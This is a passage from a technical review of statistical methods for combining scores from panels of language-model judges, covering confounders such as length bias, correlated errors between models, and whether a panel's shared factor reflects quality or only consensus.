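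Separating quality from confounders can't explain all of these gains. On FeedbackQA and the summaries, CARE-SVD beat the plain average by 12% and 5%, even though *L* had only one factor. Direct links between judges and the conversion to the rating scale may each explain part of this improvement. Unequal weights probably helped too, because the panels consisted of small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and some of them hardly responded to quality. As Ahn found with judges who gave random marks, any method that can ignore such judges has an easy advantage over the average.

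Small differences in the table warrant some caution because CARE-SVD's MAE on FeedbackQA was 0.730 in the main comparison but 0.753 in the test of the leading factor. Repeated runs within each experiment varied by only about 0.003, so the change in set-up between the two experiments affected the MAE more than repeating a run did.

### A panel with two planted judges

In another experiment on FeedbackQA, Zhao and colleagues added a confounder on purpose. They combined ten language models with two human annotators and two simple programs, one of which scored answers by length. The other program was also meant to respond to superficial features, such as the presence of certain words. CARE-SVD found these loadings:

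| | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.72 | −0.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.71 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.40 | −0.24 |
| Human 1 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Human 2 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Length program | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Second program | 0.04 | 0.29 |
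| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.01 | −0.14 |

As the rule predicts, both humans load on the first factor and hardly at all on the second, while the length program does the opposite. The table also shows that one language model, Gemma 3 1B, scores more like the length program than like the humans.

This is a fairly easy case, though. The confounder affects mainly two programs and one weak model, so it is weaker than whatever the stronger models share. A bias toward length spread across Mistral, Phi, Gemma and Llama would be much harder to separate from quality. The two columns are also orthogonal, as eigenvectors always are, so the clean separation comes partly from the method. The four best-loading models load about twice as heavily on the supposed quality factor as the humans do. The humans may be noisier judges, or the models may share something that the humans don't.

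Review-5K has no planted confounder, so Zhao and colleagues compared the other factors with measurable features of the text. Scores on the second factor had a rank correlation of 0.49 with text length, −0.39 with average sentence length and −0.38 with a measure of reading difficulty. The third factor's correlations had the opposite signs, at −0.46 for text length and 0.28 to 0.29 for the other two features.

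Zhao and colleagues treat the second and third factors as separate confounders, one associated with longer texts and the other with shorter, more complex ones. But the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, and reversing the third factor's sign makes its correlations much like those of the second. Both may therefore be parts of a single influence split across two eigenvectors. More seriously, Zhao and colleagues computed these correlations only for the factors they had already classified as confounders, so their analysis would not show whether the leading factor also correlates with length.

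Two further experiments tested CARE-SVD with superficial influences. In the first, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 small programs to serve as extra judges on FeedbackQA. One measured reading ease, and another checked whether names in the question also appeared in the answer. At each step they added the program that most reduced the error on labelled validation items. CARE-SVD did best with eight programs, when its error was 15.2% below the majority vote's and 11.1% below that of the continuous one-factor method. In the main comparison, which didn't include the programs, its error was 11% below the majority vote's and 17% below the one-factor method's. So the extra judges seem to have helped the one-factor method at least as much as CARE-SVD.

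The second experiment compared scores before and after GPT-4 had decorated an answer without changing its meaning. Adding emojis or formatting changed CARE-SVD's score by 0.375 points on average, compared with 0.506 for the plain average. Adding a fake citation changed it by 0.233, compared with 0.325. Smaller changes are better only if the scores still separate good answers from bad ones, since a method that gave every answer the same score would show no change. Dividing each change by the spread of the method's scores would be more informative.

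### An independent test with rank correlations

Ahn compared CARE and other methods with AGORA using rank correlation, which removes the problem of scale. Ahn kept the penalty weight at its default of 1 instead of tuning it on human scores. The panels were the same random groups of five language models as before, and the candidates included large models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | SummEval, 50 | SummEval, all | Topical-Chat, 50 | Topical-Chat, all | WMT22, 50 | WMT22, all |
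|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Leading eigenvector | 0.534 | 0.556 | 0.717 | 0.708 | 0.446 | 0.435 |
| CARE | 0.518 | 0.559 | 0.701 | 0.709 | 0.436 | 0.437 |

With all the items, CARE beats the plain average on every dataset, by 0.003 to 0.016. These gains look modest next to the MAE reductions Zhao and colleagues found. With 50 items, CARE ties once and loses twice.

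The middle row is the more informative comparison because it uses the leading eigenvector of the ordinary correlation matrix, without separating links from factors. CARE beats it by at most 0.003 with all the items and is clearly worse with 50 items. Splitting the precision matrix into two parts gained almost nothing in these panels.

The panels may have been too small for the split to work. Five judges have only ten correlations, and a two-factor model has nine free loadings, which leaves only one degree of freedom for detecting direct links. A fairer test would give CARE the dozen or so judges it had in the original experiments and still measure rank correlation without tuning. Neither Ahn nor Zhao and colleagues report such a test.

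### When the leading factor is the wrong one

The earlier panel of six judges shows how the rule can fail. All six judges load 0.5 on quality, and judges 1 to 3 also load 0.8 on length. Suppose CARE-SVD puts both influences into *L* and estimates it perfectly. The entries of *L* are then 2.89 within judges 1 to 3, 0.19 within judges 4 to 6, and 0.07 between the two groups.

The rule of choosing the leading eigenvector would pick the wrong factor here. That eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 8.68 and gives judges 4 to 6 only 0.03 times the weight of judges 1 to 3. The resulting score correlates at 0.53 with quality and 0.83 with length. The second eigenvector has an eigenvalue of only 0.56 and relies mainly on judges 4 to 6. Its score correlates at 0.70 with quality and almost not at all with length.

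The rule does worse here than with the covariance matrix, where the leading eigenvector's score had a correlation of 0.62 with quality. This is because the precision matrix gives more weight to judges with little unique variance. Quality and length together explain 89% of the variance in the scores of judges 1 to 3, which leaves a unique variance of 0.11, compared with 0.75 for the others. Low unique variance is a sign of reliability when quality is the only factor, but in this panel it mostly shows that a judge responds to length.

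How strong does the confounder have to be? The table gives the correlation with quality for three different length loadings:

| Length loading, judges 1–3 | Leading factor | Second factor | Plain average | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The leading factor beats the second factor in the first two rows, so a test like the one on the four scoring datasets would support the rule. But the plain average beats the leading factor in every row. Beating the other eigenvectors is therefore not enough to show that the leading one is a good estimate of quality.

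In the middle row, quality explains more of the judges' total variance than length does (1.5 against 1.08), so the rule's first premise is true. But the second premise is false, because quality and length affect some of the same judges and their effects aren't orthogonal. As a result, the leading factor's score correlates slightly more with length (0.65) than with quality (0.64).

Zhao and colleagues show both outcomes in simulations. In one simulation, a group of judges follows mainly quality, while two other groups respond strongly to a confounder but in opposite directions. The main pattern of agreement stays aligned with quality, and CARE-SVD remains accurate at every strength of the confounder, while the plain average and the majority vote become much less accurate.

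The other simulation has 36 judges. Nine respond only to quality, 24 only to the confounder and three to both. As the confounder gets stronger, CARE-SVD, the plain average and the majority vote all fall towards chance. Parisi and colleagues found the same kind of failure when their cartel became too large.

The rule works only in the simulations where its premises hold. Neither the simulations nor the covariances of a real panel can show whether those premises usually hold for real judges. In the six-judge panel, for example, swapping the labels "length" and "quality" would leave every correlation unchanged.

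### Choosing with an anchor set

The most direct alternative is to have humans score a set of items, called an anchor set, and choose the factor that agrees best with their scores, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. In the six-judge panel, one factor correlates with quality at 0.53 and the other at 0.70. If the human scores measured quality perfectly, a normal approximation gives an 82% chance of choosing the better factor with 20 items and about 95% with 60. If the human scores correlate with quality at only 0.8, reaching 95% takes about 130 items.

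But choosing one factor wastes some of the information in the anchor set. The best weights for the six-judge panel combine the two eigenvectors of *L*, with roughly 0.4 parts of the leading one to 1 part of the second. Regressing the human scores on the two factor scores would estimate this combination and, with enough items, reach the best possible correlation of 0.76. By Dawes's estimate, this regression should be worthwhile with 30 to 40 human scores because it has only two coefficients, whereas fitting a separate weight for each of the six judges would take 90 to 120.

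This also avoids the rotation problem, because the human scores determine a direction that covariances leave undetermined. But it requires the split into *S* and *L* to be roughly right and the anchor items to resemble the rest.

### Choosing without labels

Zhao and colleagues also suggest preferring a factor with balanced loadings, one that affects many competent judges to a similar degree, because a confounder tends to be concentrated in a few judges. On the FeedbackQA panel with the two programs, this criterion would correctly select the first factor, which has sizeable loadings for several models and both humans, whereas the second has large loadings for only two judges.

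In the six-judge panel, we can't use balance to tell which factor is quality. The leading eigenvector has three entries of 1 and three of 0.03, and the second has the same sizes with the two groups exchanged, so any measure of balance based on the size of the loadings gives a tie. The criterion also depends on knowing which judges are competent, which is part of what the analysis is meant to find out. A bias that affects every judge equally would look perfectly balanced, so it could be mistaken for quality.

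The earlier adjustment, which subtracts the other factors in proportion to their eigenvalues, again depends on arbitrary signs. In the six-judge panel, applying it to the leading factor of *L* changes the correlation with quality from 0.53 to either 0.50 or 0.55, depending on the signs.

Starting from the correct factor is much worse. The second eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 0.56, while the factor to be subtracted has one of 8.68, so the subtraction removes almost all of the score we wanted to improve. The score's correlation with quality falls from 0.70 to either 0.55 or −0.50, depending on the signs. The adjustment can therefore do the most damage when quality is the weaker factor, which is when a correction is most needed.

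### Third-order averages and CARE-Tensor

Third-order averages can sometimes determine the rotation without human scores. Suppose that in the six-judge panel quality is symmetric but length is skewed, with many short answers and a few very long ones, and the average of *C*³ is 1. The product of the standardised scores of judges 1, 2 and 3 then averages 0.8³ = 0.51. The average is zero for any three judges that include one of judges 4 to 6, because length doesn't affect that judge.

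These third-order averages show that one factor affects judges 1 to 3 equally and the others not at all. That rules out the loadings from the eigenvectors, which mix length with quality. The averages solve the rotation problem, but they don't show that the skewed factor is length rather than quality, so we still need another way to decide which factor to use.

CARE-Tensor needs three groups of judges, with errors that are independent between groups, to separate its four classes of items. It chooses groups that have no strong links between them in *S*. Zhao and colleagues tested this step on 10,000 items with 12 simulated judges, linked only within three groups of four. The error in the estimated class means was more than ten times as large when the judges were grouped at random as when they were grouped using the links.

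Real language models may not divide neatly into three groups. In the Ising experiments on relevance, models from different developers were almost as strongly coupled as models from the same one. These couplings are harmless if they come from a confounder that CARE-Tensor includes in its classes. But if they come from direct links between judges, no such division would make the errors independent.

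The number of items needed can also be large. Zhao and colleagues prove a guarantee in which this number grows slightly faster than the number of judges and with the inverse square of the rarest class's share of the items. If that share is 5% instead of 10%, the guarantee requires four times as many items.

After CARE-Tensor estimates the average scores in each class, it must then identify the two high-quality classes. By default, it weights each class's average scores by the leading eigenvector of *L* and picks the two classes with the highest totals. So it also relies on the rule about the leading factor, but at a later stage. If length dominates *L*, CARE-Tensor could separate quality from length correctly and then label the long answers high-quality.

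In the simulation with 36 judges, CARE-Tensor stayed accurate while CARE-SVD fell towards chance, which shows the value of third-order averages. However, Zhao and colleagues used a small labelled set to identify the high-quality classes and gave the method the correct groups of judges in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that it could have found quality without labels.

The results on real yes-or-no tasks are more encouraging. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on six datasets. The judges decide whether a comment is toxic in CivilComments, and which of two texts people preferred or rated as safer in the other five. The third column gives the result of the best of five methods that model the judges' accuracies but not confounders, chosen in hindsight for each dataset.

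| | Majority vote | Plain average | Best without confounders | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments | 69.1 | 69.0 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU-Better | 70.1 | 72.6 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU-Safer | 69.8 | 71.7 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 62.6 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summaries | 60.0 | 68.3 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

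CARE-Tensor beats the majority vote and the plain average on all six datasets, and it beats the best method that does not model confounders on five. Its largest lead over that method, almost ten points, is on summaries. Zhao and colleagues again used labelled items for tuning, this time to choose among 25 combinations of two penalty weights.

CARE-SVD is much less consistent. It is the best method on Chatbot Arena and CivilComments but loses to a simple majority vote of the same judges on both PKU datasets and on SHP. On SHP it is right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for the vote. One possible explanation is that the leading factor wasn't quality. Another is that the cut-off between preferring one text and preferring the other was badly placed, because the judges were biased towards positive values on the preference scale and covariances contain no information about where zero should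 be. CARE-Tensor does well on SHP, but the two methods differ in too many ways for that to show which explanation is right.

Zhao and colleagues also tried CARE-Tensor on answers designed to fool judges. Each answer was only a punctuation mark or a short phrase such as "Thought process:", but language models often marked them as correct. For each of the six kinds of answer, the majority vote accepted between 44% and 67%. CARE-Tensor accepted none of two kinds and between 37% and 50% of each of the other four. Every answer was wrong, so a method that rejected everything would have scored perfectly, and the test didn't measure how many correct answers CARE-Tensor would reject.

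## Whether the shared factor is quality or only consensus

Choosing between factors helps only if quality and the confounder appear as separate factors. They don't if every judge responds to both in the same proportion, as in the earlier example where each judge's loading on length was half its loading on quality. In general, suppose each judge reacts to *Q* + *cV* instead of *Q* alone. *V* is a bias, such as a liking for confident prose, that is independent of quality and has the same variance of 1:

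*xᵢ* = *aᵢ*(*Q* + *cV*) + *eᵢ*.

The covariance of two judges' scores is then *aᵢaⱼ*(1 + *c*²). If we write *λᵢ* for *aᵢ*√(1 + *c*²), this becomes *λᵢλⱼ*, which is what an unbiased panel with loadings *λᵢ* would produce. So no method based on covariances can detect *V*, however many items the judges score.

These methods recover the mixture of *Q* and *V*, which correlates with quality at 1/√(1 + *c*²), or 0.8 when *c* = 0.75. If each judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with the mixture, one judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.64, the average of five judges at 0.76 and the average of twenty at 0.79, and adding more judges cannot raise the correlation above 0.8.

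If quality and bias are normally distributed, a score that has a correlation of 0.8 with quality ranks one random pair of items in five the wrong way round. If we use the mixture to pick the best of 100 answers, the winner is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean in quality, compared with 2.5 for an unbiased score. The mixture's winner is also on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in *V*.

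Third-order averages don't help either, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. For any panel whose judges use a common scale, adding some amount *h* to the true quality of each item and subtracting the same *h* from every judge's error on that item leaves every score unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the score matrix which version is true. Disagreement between judges also stays the same, so all the judges can agree on a score that is wrong.

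We need outside information or a further assumption to tell whether the shared factor is quality or only consensus. Conditional independence is one such assumption, but it rules out *V* without any test for it.

### How far model consensus is from human consensus

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) measured this gap on two benchmarks in Indian languages. Its 42 judges were 15 language models and 27 variants with extra training or prompting. The most informative results come from five of the models, which scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight languages. Three people also rated every answer independently.

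One rubric, task quality, covers requirements that a rater can verify. Mukherjee and colleagues treat the other two, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, as subjective. (Hallucinations seem a debatable case, since a rater can often check whether an answer contains unsupported content.)

The angle between two lists of scores measures how well they agree. When each list has mean 0, the cosine of the angle is the correlation, so 0° means perfect correlation, 60° means 0.5 and 90° means none. The models' main shared axis, their first principal component, is 47.7° from the human scores on task quality, a correlation of 0.67. On the other two rubrics the angle is 64° to 66°, a correlation of just over 0.4.

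Part of each angle comes from noise in the human ratings, so we need to know how well one person's ratings match another's. On task quality, a model's scores correlate with one person's at 0.418 on average, and two people's scores correlate with each other at 0.474. The models' correlation rises to 0.519 against the mean of all three people, but the whole increase comes from averaging out human noise, so it is not fair to compare 0.519 with 0.474.

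Mukherjee and colleagues therefore hold out one person, use the mean of the other two as the reference, and compare both the models and the held-out person with it. They repeat this for each of the three people. The held-out person's average angle is what they call the human floor:

| Rubric | One model | Two models | Five models | One person (floor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 55.5° | 51.2° | 56.4° |
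| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 71.2° | 67.6° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 69.1° | 65.5° | 63.8° |

On task quality, the average of two models is closer to the reference than a person is, but on the other two rubrics even the average of five models is farther from it than a person is.

Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that no number of such models would reach it. This is doubtful because they assume that each added model helps about 0.6 times as much as the one before, whereas the gains from averaging judges with correlated errors shrink more slowly than that. The standard formula for averages, applied to the same figures, gives limits of roughly 64° for linguistic acceptability and 62° for hallucinations, level with the floor or slightly inside it.

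But one noisy person is a low bar for an unlimited panel. A better comparison is between the consensus of many models and the consensus of many people. Spearman's correction for noise estimates this correlation by dividing the model–human correlation by the square root of the product of the other two:

| Rubric | Model–model | Model–human | Human–human | Consensus–consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
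| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 0.83 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 0.67 |

The last column gives the ceiling that a large panel of such models would approach if each group shares one factor and the remaining errors are independent. A universal bias with *c* = 0.66 would produce the ceiling for task quality. The ceiling for linguistic acceptability would require *c* = 1.4, so the models would respond more to the bias than to what people value. On both subjective rubrics, the models agree with each other about as well as people agree with each other, so such a bias could not be detected from the models' agreement.

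The contrast between verifiable and subjective rubrics rests on only one verifiable rubric. It also varies by language, with a gap between model–model and model–human agreement of 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu. On the other benchmark, which covers health advice, the shared axis was 79° to 86° from the human scores. The data don't identify individual raters, so unreliable human ratings could explain much of that angle. Human raters can also be wrong, especially about hallucinations, where a model may detect a false claim that a rater misses.

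### Ranking models instead of scoring answers

Sometimes we only need to know which models give better answers overall. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask when judges' scores would be enough to determine this with unlimited data.

With pass/fail verdicts, one judge can be enough. If a share *p* of a model's answers are correct, and the judge has sensitivity *ψ* and specificity *η*, the model's pass rate is

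(1 − *η*) + (*ψ* + *η* − 1)*p*.

This rises with *p* for any judge better than chance, so the pass rates rank the models correctly even if we don't know *ψ* or *η*.

The judge must have the same error rates for every model, a condition Vossler and colleagues call constancy. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and writes briefly, while model B is right 50% of the time and writes at length. A judge passes 90% of the correct answers from both, but passes 20% of A's wrong answers and 50% of B's. A's pass rate is then 62% and B's is 70%, so the judge ranks B above A. If every judge has this weakness, adding judges won't correct the order. A judge that favours only its own answers is less of a problem, because two judges and four models are then enough to recover the ranking.

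With three or more score levels, the ranking can be undetermined even under constancy. Here is an invented example with scores from 1 to 3:

| | Share given 1 | Share given 2 | Share given 3 | True mean if the judge is perfect | True mean if the judge gives half the true 1s a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Model B | 30% | 30% | 40% | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Both accounts of the judge fit the observed scores exactly, but they rank the models in opposite orders. Vossler and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any number of judges. Their proof considers only how often each judge gives each score and leaves out which judges agree on which answers. That pattern of agreement would add information if errors were conditionally independent, but a bias shared by all the judges would distort that analysis too.

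In practice the ranking was often stable. Vossler and colleagues relaxed the constancy assumption step by step on five datasets, and on three of them the new rankings correlated above 0.95 with the original ones. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, which has three score levels, and to 0.77 on MMLU Pro, which has two. The number of levels didn't predict which rankings were fragile.

Accounting for uncertainty about the judges mainly improved the error bars. On Omni-MATH, the resulting 95% intervals contained a model's true rank 74% of the time, compared with 37% for intervals that accounted only for sampling error.

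### Do different models make different mistakes?

A universal bias makes judges wrong on the same items, so we can look for its effects if we have an answer key. In the invented panel with *c* = 0.75, each judge's score has a variance of 0.59 when quality is held fixed, and *V* contributes 0.23 of that 0.59. Any two judges' errors therefore correlate at 0.39.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same average correlation, 0.39, between the errors of nine models from seven developers that judged how sentences relate logically. The match is rough because each judgment was either right or wrong. Kohli computed the correlation matrix of the errors and divided the number of judges by its largest eigenvalue. Independent errors would give an eigenvalue of 1 and nine votes. The eigenvalue was 4.17, so the panel was equivalent to 2.16 independent votes, close to what Li and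 colleagues found for 32 models.

When all nine models on the panel gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of a panel whose members made independent errors. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included items on which 100 human annotators disagreed. But the panel was also equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

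Stronger models don't seem to be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The average was 0.21 for ten judges built from five small open-weight models.

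Errors of frontier models and small models had a correlation of 0.07. A panel of six frontier judges and five small ones was worth 3.8 independent votes, compared with 1.4 for the three frontier models alone. But the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate, at 91.5% compared with 93.3% for those three. Much of what the small models add is noise, which partly explains why their errors are so weakly correlated with those of the frontier models.

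Shared errors can also be very specific. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

The highest figure comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among people. The 0.77 probably overstates the shared bias, because an event nobody could foresee pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

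Choosing judges from different developers helps less than we might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why. If two judges wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors correlate at *ρ*, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With *p*₁ = *p*₂ = 0.2, lowering *ρ* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both judges accept only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict from its internal activations and found the same drop in *ρ* when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, but it rose slightly when they read the activations another way.

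### When consensus is the quantity we want

So far we have assumed that an item's quality doesn't depend on what the judges think, but for some questions it does. Whether a greeting is polite in a village depends on what the villagers regard as polite, so a belief they all share about its politeness can't be a bias.

Romney and colleagues designed cultural consensus theory for such questions. Their model of a true-or-false questionnaire supposes that informant *i* knows the culture's answer with probability *Dᵢ* and otherwise guesses. Two informants then give the same answer with probability

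*DᵢDⱼ* + (1 − *DᵢDⱼ*)/2.

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives *DᵢDⱼ*, the rank-one pattern again. For example, informants with competences of 0.8 and 0.5 agree on 70% of the questions, which gives 0.4. The loadings now measure how well each informant knows the culture, and the weighted vote estimates what its members believe. The students' belief about the star of *Spartacus* counted as an error in their test of general knowledge, but it would have been the correct answer in a study of what students believe.

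The theory applies only to a single culture, which researchers usually check by testing whether the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second. The students' ratio was 5.1.

This rule is more lenient than it looks. Suppose informants split into two equal groups whose standards correlate at *r*, and every informant has the same loading on their own group's standard. Once we repair the diagonal, the ratio is (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*), which reaches 3 when *r* is 0.5. The earlier panel of two accuracy judges and two style judges would pass as a single culture. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes a different measure of fit, based on how much a model reduces prediction error.

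Consensus can be the right target only if the judges belong to the group whose opinion we want, as villagers do when they are asked about their own manners. Language models aren't authorities on which sentences Marathi speakers find natural, and a corrected correlation of 0.58 between the models' consensus and the human one suggests that it is a poor substitute.

### EigenBench: an eigenvector of trust

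In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) apply weighted consensus to the values of language models. They write down a set of values, such as universal kindness, and have models respond to everyday questions. Other models then compare the responses in pairs and judge which fits the values better. Chang and colleagues use these comparisons to estimate a trust matrix *T*, where *Tᵢⱼ* is the probability that judge *i* would pick model *j*'s response as the best of all.

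Model *j*'s score *tⱼ* is its average trust, weighted by the scores of the judges themselves:

*tⱼ* = *t*₁*T*₁ⱼ + *t*₂*T*₂ⱼ + … + *tₖTₖⱼ*.

This looks circular, but it has a unique solution once the scores add up to 1. Here is an invented example with three models:

| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Judge B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Judge C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
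| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Eigenvector scores | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The scores are in the ratio 8:7:6. For A, 8 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.2 = 8. C trusts itself most, but its opinion counts less because the others trust it less.

Both methods use a leading eigenvector, but a trust matrix differs from a covariance matrix. Its rows are judges and its columns are the models they judge, and it isn't symmetric, because judge A can trust B more than B trusts A. Each row sums to 1, so the leading eigenvalue is always 1, whether or not the judges agree. All the entries are positive, so the signs of the scores are unambiguous.

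Covariance methods give weight to a judge whose scores agree with the other judges' scores, while EigenBench gives weight to a judge whose own responses the others rate highly, even if its verdicts are unusual. EigenBench's weighting makes sense only if models that act on the values well also judge them well. Chang and colleagues think this is probably true of kindness but doubt it for plain speaking.

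Chang and colleagues tested the method on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with 15 models judging each other's answers without an answer key. The ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order. They compare this with random rankings, but an equally weighted vote would be a harder test. The premise that the shared factor is quality is safer here than for values, since a model that can answer a science question can usually recognise the right answer.

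Two people's assessments of kindness differed about as much as a person's and a model's. This is encouraging, but if people vary a lot among themselves, as they did in Mukherjee and colleagues' data, the comparison could miss a bias that the models share.

### What can break the tie

Human anchors are the most direct way to tell quality from consensus, but each anchor item needs at least two independent raters. Suppose the panel's factor correlates with one person's scores at 0.57. The correlation could be below 1 because of the panel's bias or the person's noise. If two people's scores correlate at 0.5, Spearman's correction gives 0.57/√0.5 ≈ 0.8, so the person's noise explains only part of the shortfall.

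Afrin and Shihab show that without such a correction, if we measure every judge's error against the same noisy anchor, the anchor's noise adds the same amount to every entry of the error covariance matrix and looks exactly like a universal bias. They fix this by using a second anchor. If we measure judge *i*'s error against the first anchor and judge *j*'s against the second, the noise no longer adds to the covariance, provided the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors.

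They recommend anchors that work differently, such as an exact checking program and a separate judge. If the separate judge is a language model that shares *V* with the panel, measuring errors against it would hide the bias.

Another option is to combine judges with different known biases. Suppose the first panel responds to *Q* + 0.75*V* and a second responds to *Q* − 0.75*V*. Averaging the two factors cancels *V* and leaves only quality. The factors correlate at only 0.28, so the covariances would show that the panels differ. But they would also fit an unbiased first panel, so we would need outside knowledge to justify weighting the two factors equally.

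If we can measure *V* directly, as we can with length, we can subtract it from the factor, but this may remove quality as well as bias. In the invented panel, the factor correlates with *V* at 0.6, and subtracting 0.6*V* leaves only quality. But an unbiased panel would show the same correlation if longer answers really were better, and the 0.6*V* we subtracted would then be part of the quality.

An experiment can separate these cases by changing only an answer's length and having the judges score both versions. Unbiased judges would give both versions the same score. In the invented panel, raising *V* by one standard deviation while quality stays the same raises each judge's score by 0.48.

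*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes such a test, which adds harmless padding to answers. The measured bias was 0.547 for a small Qwen model and about 0.13 for MiniMax, one of the stronger judges. Because the bias differs so much between judges, it is unlikely to be proportional to each judge's response to quality, so the covariances should contain some trace of it. But such tests only find biases that somebody thought to look for, and it can be hard to change one attribute without affecting quality.

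Logical contradictions can reveal some shared errors without human scores. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them, and two models that accept both share that error. This is consistent with Afrin and Shihab's proof, because the knowledge that one claim in each pair is false comes from outside the scores.

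In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to show that at least 11% were. Checking for contradictions misses consistent errors, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their text answers, and the rest were indistinguishable from agreement on the truth.
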